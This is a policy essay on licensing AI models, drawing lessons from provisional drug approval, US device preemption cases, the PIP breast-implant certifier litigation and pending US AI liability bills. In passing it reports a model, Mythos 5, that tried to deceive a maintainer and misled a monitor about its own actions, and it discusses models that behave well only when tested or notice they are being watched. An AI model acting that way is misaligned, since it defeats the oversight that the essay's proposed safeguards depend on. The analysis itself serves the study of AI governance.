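A licensing body could issue a provisional licence while the evidence on a model's alignment was still immature. It might read, "This model behaved acceptably in tests. Nobody yet knows whether it behaves as well in ordinary use." The medical experiments suggest such wording would reduce false assurance but not eliminate it. The body should test the wording before using it, preferably on the managers who decide what access a model gets. It could randomly assign them different versions of the licence and compare which safeguards they choose to keep. The warning would also need to appear wherever the developer advertised the licence, since a manager who saw only the word "licensed" might never look for it.

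Warnings work better for drugs than they would for AI. A cancer patient who takes a provisionally approved drug bears most of the risk personally and may have no good alternative. A company that deploys a provisionally licensed model can expose people who never see the licence, such as the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive. The company can also usually keep using an older model instead. A provisional licence would therefore need conditions as well as a warning. The licensing body could limit the number of customers at first, or require human approval before the model does anything that affects outsiders.

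### A confirmatory trial for an AI model

Tests in simulated settings are a surrogate for a model's behavior in ordinary use, and nobody has established how well they predict it. Repeating those tests after release would have the same weakness as the confirmatory studies for the 19 cancer indications, in which companies reused their original surrogate. A real confirmatory study would have to examine what the model did when people used it for their own work.

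The developer and the licensing body could agree in advance which acts count as serious misconduct. Independent reviewers would then examine a random sample of real sessions, with protections for users' privacy. The developer could also assign some of the same work at random to an older model for comparison. It would have to do this early, because customers who already had the new model might refuse to go back, much as women who could get Makena had little reason to risk a placebo.

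Such a study could be much faster than a drug trial. If reviewers found no serious misconduct in 300,000 independent sessions, they could be 95% confident that the rate of detectable misconduct was below about 1 in 100,000. A model with ten million sessions a day would produce 300,000 sessions in under an hour, although reviewing them would take far longer. If the reviewers noticed only one in ten serious lapses, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 1 in 10,000. They would probably need help from other AI models, which can be misled by a model's own account of its actions, as Anthropic's monitor was.

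Real sessions would make it harder for the model to behave well only in tests, but it might still detect that someone was monitoring it. The study would also provide little evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in a billion sessions, or only after someone gave the model new powers. The body could upgrade the licence for the uses the reviewers had examined and keep the provisional warning for the rest.

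Makena's history suggests that a provisional licence should expire on a fixed date unless the developer supplies the results. The FDA had to go through a long procedure to end Makena's approval, so the manufacturer benefited from delay. Automatic expiry would remove that advantage, because a developer that delayed would lose its licence. The licensing body might still face pressure to grant an extension if many companies depended on the model, which is another reason to limit its use at first.

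AI developers also replace their models much faster than drug companies replace drugs. A developer could let the study of one model lapse because it already had a successor to sell, then obtain a new provisional licence with equally little evidence. It might repeat this for years without completing a study. The licensing body could prevent this by refusing to license the next model while the study of the previous one was overdue.

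## Approved medical devices: whom injured patients could sue

Approval of a medical device can affect whether patients injured by it get compensation. In the United States, the FDA's strictest form of approval protects a device's manufacturer from most lawsuits. In France, women with defective breast implants have won damages from the company that certified the manufacturer. If an international body licensed AI models, injured people could be unable to sue either the developer or the licensing body, because the licence might protect the developer and international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits.

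### A burst catheter

In 1996, shortly after Charles Riegel had a heart attack, his doctor used a balloon catheter made by Medtronic to widen one of his coronary arteries. The label advised against using it in arteries as calcified as Riegel's and warned doctors not to inflate it beyond 8 atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times, to 10 atmospheres, and the fifth time it burst. Riegel went on life support and needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife, Donna, sued Medtronic under New York law, alleging faults in the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

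The FDA had approved the catheter in 1994 through premarket approval, its most demanding device review. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application. It weighs the likely benefits against the risks and approves a device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer then needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, label or manufacturing process that would affect safety.

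Medtronic argued that federal law preempted, or displaced, the state-law claims. In 1976 Congress had barred states from subjecting a device to any safety requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one in February 2008. It reasoned that the FDA's approval had set detailed requirements for this particular catheter, and that a New York jury's finding of negligent design would conflict with them, because it would in effect require Medtronic to sell a different catheter.

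The ruling covers most of the usual grounds for suing a manufacturer. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists claims over design, testing, labelling and marketing among those that premarket approval can block, along with strict liability claims, which do not require an injured person to prove carelessness.

A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's own rules, because the state's requirement then runs parallel to the federal one. For instance, if a factory made a catheter's wall thinner than the approved specification and the catheter burst, the patient could claim damages. The Riegels made such a claim about manufacturing, but the trial court found for Medtronic on it. According to the Drug and Device Law Blog, which takes the defendants' side, *Riegel* left plaintiffs essentially nothing but parallel claims. A federal court in New York was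 still applying the rule in March 2026, in a case about a cochlear implant that had allegedly let in fluid and short-circuited. But a parallel claim doesn't help a patient if the manufacturer made the device exactly as approved, however bad the approved design was.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought Congress had never meant to bar these lawsuits. Congress had acted after many women were injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that about 2.2 million American women used. Lawmakers knew of more than 500 lawsuits over the device, but Ginsburg found no sign that they wanted to stop such suits. They also created no federal compensation to replace them. She thought they wrote the preemption clause to control state approval schemes like California's. Justice John Paul Stevens largely agreed with her history but voted with the majority because the clause's wording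 covered more than Congress had foreseen. A clause in an AI licensing law meant to stop regulators from duplicating each other's work could also stop injured people from suing.

### Lighter reviews and approved drugs

Twelve years earlier, Medtronic had lost a similar case. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her Medtronic pacemaker failed, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Supreme Court let her claims go ahead. The FDA had cleared part of the pacemaker through a lighter process, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency spent an average of 20 hours on each of these reviews. Equivalence does not prove that a device is safe, because the older device may never have been reviewed for safety either. The Court therefore found that the FDA had not set safety requirements for the pacemaker that a jury's award could contradict.

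Most devices get the lighter review. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32, so only about one in a hundred got the stronger protection from lawsuits. The Supreme Court has not decided how the rule applies to "de novo" devices, which are too novel to be equivalent to anything on the market and may use machine learning. Simon and Shachar, in *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, expect that patients will be able to sue over these devices, though they are not certain. They would welcome that result because lawsuits would be a backup when regulators misjudge a new technology.

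Drugs do not fit the pattern suggested by *Riegel* and *Lohr*, in which a deeper review gives the manufacturer more protection from lawsuits. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug and some of it entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug and its label, which warned of this danger. Levine argued that the label should have told clinics not to use the riskier method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld her award by six votes to three, because Wyeth, the manufacturer, could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, and there was no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change.

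Ginsburg had pointed out a year earlier that drug approval is at least as rigorous as premarket approval of devices. The main difference is that Congress wrote a preemption clause for devices but never wrote a similar one for prescription drugs. A thorough review therefore shields a manufacturer mostly where legislators have decided it should. Without a similar clause, even a very demanding AI licence might leave developers open to lawsuits.

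### One expert judgement or many juries

The best argument for the shield is that a regulator considers every patient, while a jury sees only the one who was harmed. Suppose one heart device saves 100 patients and kills 5, while a more cautious design saves 80 and kills 1. The first saves a net 95 lives and the second 79. But the families of the five can sue, and a jury may hear that the cautious design would have killed four fewer people, while the 20 extra patients saved by the first design have no part in the trial. If juries in several states each punished a different feature of the design, the manufacturer might withdraw it, even though the regulator was right to approve it.

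The argument is much weaker if the regulator has missed something. Ginsburg quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who thought that even the most thorough review might miss a device's problems, and that lawsuits gave consumers separate protection. In *Wyeth*, the Court said that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially once the drugs are on sale. A plaintiff can also make a company hand over internal documents that a regulator may not know exist. A lawsuit over the 737 MAX, for example, might have forced Boeing to disclose the test in which its own pilot took more than ten seconds to respond.

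Research on medical devices partly supports both arguments. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combined records of lawsuits with records of new products from leading device firms. During a lawsuit, both the defendants and firms that had not been sued introduced substantially fewer new devices of the type in dispute. However, the slowdown was temporary and did not spread to other types of device, and the firms did not file fewer patents.

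Galasso and Luo also found that preemption substantially changed the likelihood of litigation, and that lawsuits appeared to lead firms to develop safer devices. The safety result is more tentative because lawsuits tend to follow unusually bad products, so some of the later improvement might have happened anyway. Still, it is some evidence against the fear that lawsuits slow innovation without making anyone safer.

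In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied types of device that the FDA moved to a lighter class of review. After device types left the strictest class, patent filings rose and the new patents were cited more often. An earlier version of the study also reported that harm from some device types fell after deregulation, perhaps because manufacturers faced more lawsuits and took more care. Regulators choose which devices to move, and presumably choose the better understood ones, so these results don't show that deregulating every device would be safe. But they are a reason to doubt that adding a review always makes a product safer if the review also removes the threat of lawsuits.

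Protecting manufacturers from lawsuits can also shift liability to others. *Responses to Liability Immunization* found that doctors changed how they used devices after *Riegel*, which was consistent with liability shifting towards them. If a licence protected AI developers in the same way, people might instead sue the hospital or bank that used the model. That could make deployers more vigilant and partly offset the licence's false assurance. But a hospital can't inspect a model's training or read the developer's internal tests, so it might have to pay for faults that only the developer could have prevented.

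### A long review with weak science

The FDA's 1,200 hours of review are informative because engineers know how to test a catheter. They can measure the pressure at which it bursts, repeat the test on hundreds of copies, and expect the next copy to behave similarly. A licensing body that spent just as long on a model's alignment evidence might find omissions or errors in the application, but the extra hours would not overcome evaluation awareness.

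In *Riegel*, the Court asked whether the FDA had formally reviewed the catheter for safety and set requirements for it, and did not examine how good the FDA's evidence was. An AI developer could use the same reasoning to argue that a long review ending in a finding of "reasonable assurance" protects it from lawsuits, even if the reviewers relied on tests that could not justify the finding. Legislators who wanted to prevent this would have to make any such protection depend on the strength of the evidence.

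The size of the liability shield affects how much care a developer takes. Suppose a licensed model has a 10% chance of causing $200 million of harm to other people, and $10 million of extra monitoring would reduce the chance to 4%. The monitoring would prevent $12 million of expected harm, so a developer that had to pay for the harm would buy it. A fully shielded developer would save nothing in damages by doing so. The regulator could make the monitoring a condition of the licence, but only if its tests had shown that the monitoring was necessary.

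Lawsuits are an imperfect substitute for such a condition. If victims could prove only half of their losses, the developer would expect monitoring to save it only $6 million in damages and would not spend $10 million on it. AI could make proof harder than it was for Riegel, who knew which catheter had burst. Someone whose bank details leaked might never learn that an AI model was involved.

Ginsburg described a middle course that most American states already followed in other cases. A manufacturer could present a regulator's approval of its product as evidence that it had taken care, and the jury could weigh that with the other evidence. An AI licence used this way would not block any claim, but a jury could still give it too much weight.

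In the earlier illustration, 80 of 840 licensed models, or 9.5%, were dangerous. A court, however, hears only about models that have already harmed someone. If dangerous models are ten times as likely as safe ones to cause such an injury, 80 dangerous models produce as many injuries as 800 safe ones would. The chance that a licensed model in court is dangerous is then 800 / (800 + 760), or about 51%, compared with about 71% without any licensing. The licence is therefore some evidence in the developer's favour, but a juror who assumed that the model in the case had only a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous would greatly underestimate that chance.

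### PIP: a certificate for the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world with a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European Union rules. To use the mark, PIP needed a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess manufacturers. PIP chose and paid the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. In 1997, TÜV approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. In 2004, it approved a design file that specified a medical silicone gel from the supplier NuSil.

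By then PIP was already filling implants with an unapproved gel. Criminal investigators established that it had done so since October 2002, according to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023). The implants contained industrial-grade silicone seven times cheaper than the medical kind, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. TÜV announced its audits in advance, and PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel before each one. They also removed purchases of it from the company's computer records.

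TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never reported a breach of the rules, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. A commercial court later found that TÜV had never taken an implant from the production line to analyse its contents. The French medicines agency, rather than a plaintiff's lawyer, exposed the fraud when it inspected the factory in March 2010, after the implants had been rupturing unusually often.

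By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of victims at 400,000, mostly in Latin America, while DW's *PIP breast implants* gives about 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries. More than half of the 30,000 French women with PIP implants had them removed, and French authorities counted 7,500 who had suffered a malfunction, leak, infection or inflammation. PIP went into liquidation within weeks of the inspection, and a criminal court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison. Neither he nor the company could compensate so many people, so the women sued TÜV.

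### What a certifier has to notice

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's highest civil court asked the European Union's top court what the rules had required TÜV to do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might break the rules, the body had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court also held that certification exists to protect the people who use the devices, and left each country to decide whether those users could claim damages from a careless notified body.

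A certifier had to examine the business records only if something looked wrong, but at PIP the clearest warning sign was in those records. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, because the lower courts had found nothing that should have made TÜV suspicious.

TÜV's auditors acknowledged that they had checked PIP's purchasing department, as they normally did early in an audit. The records there showed that PIP had bought none of the approved NuSil gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants. PIP had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the records but had not added fake purchases of NuSil. France's Cour de cassation accepted that the lack of NuSil purchases was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit, and that such a visit would have exposed the fraud.

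The French courts took ten years to settle that TÜV was at fault.

| Date | Court | Ruling on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | At fault; provisional payments of €3,400 each to 1,700 women |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, in a new case | At fault; provisional payments of €3,000 each to more than 20,000 women |
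| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling overturned; Paris appeal court to rehear the case |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in the newer case | At fault, but about 6,200 women's claims rejected for lack of evidence |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | At fault, but only from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault confirmed; Lyon appeal court to reconsider the period and other claims |

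After the 2015 ruling, the women who had received provisional payments technically had to return them, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported at the time. The 2023 rulings made the finding of fault final but left open which women TÜV has to compensate. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory, because PIP began the fraud in late 2002 and the audit that should have caught it took place in November 2004. If the Lyon court decides that TÜV's responsibility began only with that audit, women who received their implants earlier may get nothing from TÜV. Their implants could be just as defective, but a certifier's liability depends on what it should have noticed by then.

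TÜV can reasonably argue that it has become a substitute for the real culprit, PIP, which committed the deception. After the ruling, TÜV's lawyer complained that PIP was missing from the proceedings. TÜV also argued that reports of ruptures gave it no warning, because until 2007 PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other manufacturers'. That is a fair answer to the claim that injuries should have alerted TÜV, but it doesn't explain the missing gel.

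The sums are large for a certifier. In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that a lawyer for the victims had earlier put the total at €6 billion, by multiplying €15,000 by 400,000 patients. Many of those patients will never sue, so the real total is likely to be much lower. Still, a certifier expecting claims on this scale would have good reason to check the gel.

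### Surprise visits and stock checks

The European Union replaced its medical device rules in 2017, and the new regulation took effect in 2021. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once a year, make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and test samples of devices. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials a manufacturer bought or made matches the number of devices it finished. Such a check in 2004 would have exposed PIP. Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance, and manufacturers must be able to cover potential claims.

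An AI licensing body could adopt similar checks. It could inspect without notice, because a developer that expects an audit can prepare much as PIP's employees did, by tidying its records or pausing a risky experiment. It could also buy access to the model as an ordinary customer to check that it matches the version the developer submitted, and compare the computing time the developer paid for with the training runs it declared. A large unexplained gap would resemble PIP's 20,000 implants with no matching gel purchases, though the comparison would be less exact because developers use computing for many purposes.

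Like wider access for inspectors, these checks would do little about faults the developer had not discovered. TÜV's failure was fairly easy to prove in the end because PIP used a different gel from the one in its design file. A person harmed by a misaligned model might find no such mismatch, and could have trouble showing what a careful licensing body would have noticed.

### A licensor with immunity

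The women could sue TÜV because it is a private company. An international body would usually be immune from lawsuits, so that no single member state's courts can control it. The United Nations relied on its immunity when victims sued over the cholera its peacekeepers brought to Haiti in 2010, which killed thousands of people. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 2016 without deciding whether the United Nations had been negligent.

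In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court narrowed this protection for some organisations. Farmers and fishermen in Gujarat, India, had sued the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, over a coal-fired power station for which it had lent $450 million. They said the power station had polluted their air and water and damaged their fishing. The corporation's internal watchdog had criticised how it supervised the project.

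A 1945 American law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. The corporation argued that this meant the almost complete immunity that governments had in 1945. The Court decided, by seven votes to one, that it meant the immunity governments have now, which does not cover commercial activities with a sufficient connection to the United States.

The plaintiffs still lost, because lower courts dismissed their case again on the grounds that it was based on conduct in India. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time. The Court's earlier ruling also lets an organisation's founding treaty grant fuller immunity, as the United Nations' rules do.

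*Jam* would probably help victims of a licensed AI model even less. A private bank could make a loan, but licensing a model is a regulator's work, which American courts do not normally treat as commercial. Another exception to immunity covers some injuries in the United States, but it excludes officials' discretionary decisions, and deciding whether weak alignment evidence is good enough for a licence would involve a great deal of discretion.

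Complete immunity would remove one reason for the body to be careful, but unlimited liability could be worse. A body facing billions in claims might refuse nearly every model, or member states might stop paying for it. Its founding treaty could instead waive immunity, up to a fixed amount, for a few serious failures, such as ignoring plain signs that an application was false. That is close to the fault the French courts found in TÜV. The treaty could also set aside part of each licence fee for a fund that pays victims without requiring them to prove fault, as the United States does for people injured by childhood vaccines.

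Above all, the treaty should not protect both the developer and the licensing body from lawsuits. If the licensing body is immune, the treaty should let people sue the developer even when it has complied with its licence, and require the developer to carry enough insurance to pay them. When the manufacturer PIP collapsed, its victims could still sue the certifier. If the developer and the licensing body were both protected and there was no compensation fund, people harmed by a licensed model would have nobody to claim from.

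## AI bills that would protect compliant developers from lawsuits

A clause that Congress had written 32 years earlier protected Medtronic from most of the Riegels' claims. Since 2025, American legislators have considered several bills that would similarly protect AI developers who publish certain documents or pass certain checks. One of these, California's SB 813, became law in September 2026, but by then legislators had removed the protection for developers.

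Under an absolute bar, a claim fails even if the developer was careless. A rebuttable presumption of due care is weaker, because the court assumes the developer was careful but lets the injured person prove otherwise. Preemption of state safety law stops states from imposing their own rules on developers, but may still allow ordinary claims for damages.

| Measure | What it asks for | Effect on lawsuits | Latest status |
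|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California), 2025 drafts | Certification by a private body | Immunity, later a presumption of due care | Replaced |
| SB 813, final text | Nothing, since audits are voluntary | An audit counts as evidence | Law from January 2027 |
| RISE Act (federal) | Published documents about the model | Bars claims over errors in professionals' use | In Senate committee |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Published safety protocol and transparency report | Bars claims over the largest disasters | Back in committee since May 2026 |
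| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Safety framework, audits and, for the largest developers, a licensed assessor | No bar for developers, but broad immunity for assessors | In House committees |
| Anthropic's leaked draft (federal) | Review by self-certified evaluators | No reported bar on damages, but state courts could not suspend a model | Under revision |

The RISE Act, SB 3444 and the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress and Illinois General Assembly end, unless legislators pass them first. If they lapse, their sponsors could reintroduce them.

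### How SB 813 lost its shield

State Senator Jerry McNerney originally proposed SB 813 as a voluntary certification scheme that would make certified developers eligible for what his office called "certain legal protections". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the protection in the March 2025 version as civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model. By May, the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The presumption covered claims for personal injury and property damage if the model was certified when the injury happened. Since an injured person normally has to prove carelessness anyway, the presumption's effect would have depended on how much contrary evidence courts required to rebut it.

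According to the successive summaries of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the private certifiers would have needed a plan for dealing with risks including weapons, cyberattacks and a model's autonomy. Autonomy was the risk most closely related to alignment. The attorney general would have set minimum requirements for the plans, but each certifier would have proposed its own approach. A court might therefore have presumed that a developer was careful because its model had passed a private body's unproven alignment test.

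Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one, and the agency must state prominently that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI model. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

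That wording refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result. A judge would probably let the injured person show that the auditor criticised the developer. But a developer could cite an audit that found nothing wrong because it covered very little. The law defines these audits as checks on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a good audit might contain no evidence about a model's propensities.

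The non-profit Fathom sponsored the bill, AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Without the protection from lawsuits, the bill offered companies much less in return for joining.

### Immunity in exchange for documents

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would give certain AI developers immunity from civil liability for errors that AI makes when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use it to serve their clients. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

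To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and explain the model's limitations and failure modes to professionals, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. A model card summarises how the developer trained and tested the model, and a specification describes how the developer wants it to behave. Neither document has to show that the model behaves that way. Anthropic could have published an excellent specification for Mythos 5 without knowing how the model would act on a long, difficult task.

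Sen. Lummis denies that this protection is blanket immunity. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), published by her office, emphasises that professionals would still have to verify what the system produces and stand behind their advice. This division of labour is reasonable when a doctor can check a suggested dose before prescribing it. It works less well if a law firm leaves a model to handle correspondence overnight, because nobody can check an email before the model sends it. Injured clients could still sue the firm, but the firm might have to pay for a fault that only the developer could have found.

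Illinois SB 3444 would protect developers in much worse disasters. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms", the bill's term for events on the scale of mass casualties, unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). This protection would not depend on anyone finding that the protocol worked. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support for the bill as a shift for a company that had mostly fought restrictive legislation.

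The shield applies only to critical harms. If a careless developer's model emptied one person's bank account, that person could sue for negligence, but the victims of a catastrophe caused by the same carelessness could not.

### Immunity for the assessor

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would protect the assessor instead of the developer. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan proposed it in July 2026. The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Those with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would report at least every six months.

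Alignment would matter to these reports because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the bill doesn't prescribe an alignment test. Each assessor would propose its own methods, and a Commerce official would decide whether they were adequate. The assessor would then judge whether the developer's precautions ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very profitable or useful model could therefore pass despite a considerable risk of disaster.

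Victims of a catastrophe could sue the developer but almost never the assessor. A licensed assessor would be immune from all claims arising from the catastrophe except those for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, so people who lost only property could claim nothing from it. An assessor that followed the rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove such misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the assessor's documents until it had had a chance to seek dismissal.

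The French courts found that TÜV Rheinland had been careless, so under a rule like this one, it would have owed the women with PIP implants nothing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the assessors' duties but doesn't mention their immunity.

The bill does give assessors another reason to be careful, because the department must revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Each report must also describe its scope, period, methods and any limits on the assessor's access, and the developer must publish a redacted version, which would help readers see what the assessor had checked. Without some immunity, few firms might accept work in which one mistake could bankrupt them, but a cap on damages would solve that problem and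 still let victims sue.

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt state rules on how developers disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits and report incidents. It would keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so an ordinary negligence claim should survive. In *Riegel*, however, the Supreme Court treated a jury's verdict as a state requirement. A developer might therefore argue that the Act preempts a lawsuit blaming it for not disclosing a test result. The exception for general laws makes this argument fairly weak, but Congress could remove the doubt with a sentence that expressly preserves claims for damages.

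A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) does not describe any immunity from damages in the bill. Developers would need outside evaluators, but the evaluators could certify themselves. State legislatures and state courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to do so. An injured person might therefore win compensation after a disaster even though state courts could not have suspended the model to prevent it.

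Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, argued that such an order would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the preemption language was not precise enough. The company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

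### Duties without immunity

Three states have passed laws that impose safety duties on frontier developers without protecting them from lawsuits. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 take effect a year later. The three laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028.

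None of the three laws makes compliance a defence to a claim for damages, but they do not make it easier to sue either. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that only state authorities can enforce SB 315. Someone harmed by a model would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law, although a published framework could be useful evidence if the developer had ignored it.

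California also passed a law in 2025, AB 316, that prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Companies might otherwise have used this defence when a misaligned model caused harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its analysis of the bill that people are generally liable for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care, and that the bill's supporters wanted that principle to keep applying to AI.

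The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A person who suffers an injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Companies cannot use the directive to recover financial losses.

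Official approval is not a defence under the directive, though a court may consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. The court must presume a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

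A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. An AI developer could argue that no available test would have revealed its model's bad tendencies. Weak alignment science might then protect the developer more than a licence would. The argument should become harder to make as evaluators publish their methods. Since October 2026, for instance, developers have been able to read how the UK AI Security Institute drew out misconduct on long tasks.

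### What a shield does to precautions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, sets out a standard theory of when to use lawsuits or regulation. Lawsuits work well when a company knows more about its risks than the regulator does, because the threat of paying damages gives it a reason to act on what it knows. Regulation works better when the company could not afford to pay for the harm or would probably never be sued. Shavell also counted the cost of running each system, which tends to favour lawsuits because courts get involved only after harm occurs.

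Frontier AI developers know much more about their models than regulators do, which favors relying on lawsuits. But a disaster could cost more than a developer owns, and victims of smaller harms may never learn that a model was responsible, which favors regulation. Shavell concluded that such cases usually need both, and that compliance should not automatically excuse a company, because a regulator sets a minimum for everyone and some companies should do more.

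Suppose a licensed developer's staff find that monitoring overnight tasks would cost $1 million and prevent $5 million in expected harm, but the licence does not require it. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy the monitoring. One fully shielded from lawsuits would have no legal reason to, though it might still do so to protect its reputation or its users.

Partial liability is enough to make the developer buy the monitoring, as long as it expects to pay for more than a fifth of the harm. If victims would normally recover half of their losses, the monitoring saves the developer $2.5 million. If a presumption of due care reduced their recovery to a tenth, the monitoring would save only $0.5 million, less than it costs, and the developer would not buy it. A presumption that is hard to rebut can therefore lead developers to drop as many precautions as an absolute bar on lawsuits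 would.

Lawsuits give developers less reason to prevent harms too large for them to pay for. If the monitoring prevented the same $5 million of expected harm by removing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5 billion disaster, it would be worth just $0.5 million to a developer with $500 million, which could lose only what it has. That developer would not buy the monitoring even without a liability shield, so a regulator would have to require it. A developer worth more than $1 billion would have enough to lose to justify buying it. SB 3444 would remove this incentive from the largest developers, which are the most able to pay.

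Liability can also produce too much caution. If a precaution cost $8 million and prevented $5 million in harm, a developer should skip it. But if juries usually awarded twice the real losses, taking the precaution would save the developer $10 million in damages, so the developer might take it anyway, or might decide not to release a useful model. A liability shield would prevent that waste. Whether the shield does more good than harm depends on whether courts or regulators make worse mistakes, and regulators without reliable alignment tests would make serious ones.

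### Arguments for a shield

McNerney originally argued that legal protection would persuade developers to join a voluntary scheme. This can be a good bargain. Suppose certification requires $3 million of precautions that developers would not otherwise have taken, because victims can seldom trace the harm. If these precautions prevent $10 million in harm, the net gain is $7 million. Because of the shield, society loses the overnight monitoring, which was worth a net $4 million, so the bargain leaves society $3 million better off. But if the certifier relies on weak tests and its precautions prevent only $5 million in harm, they yield a net gain of $2 million, and the bargain leaves society $2 million worse off.

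The argument does not apply well to an international licence, because developers would need the licence whether or not it protected them from lawsuits. Such protection might make companies less likely to oppose the treaty, but California, New York and Illinois passed their laws on frontier models without offering it.

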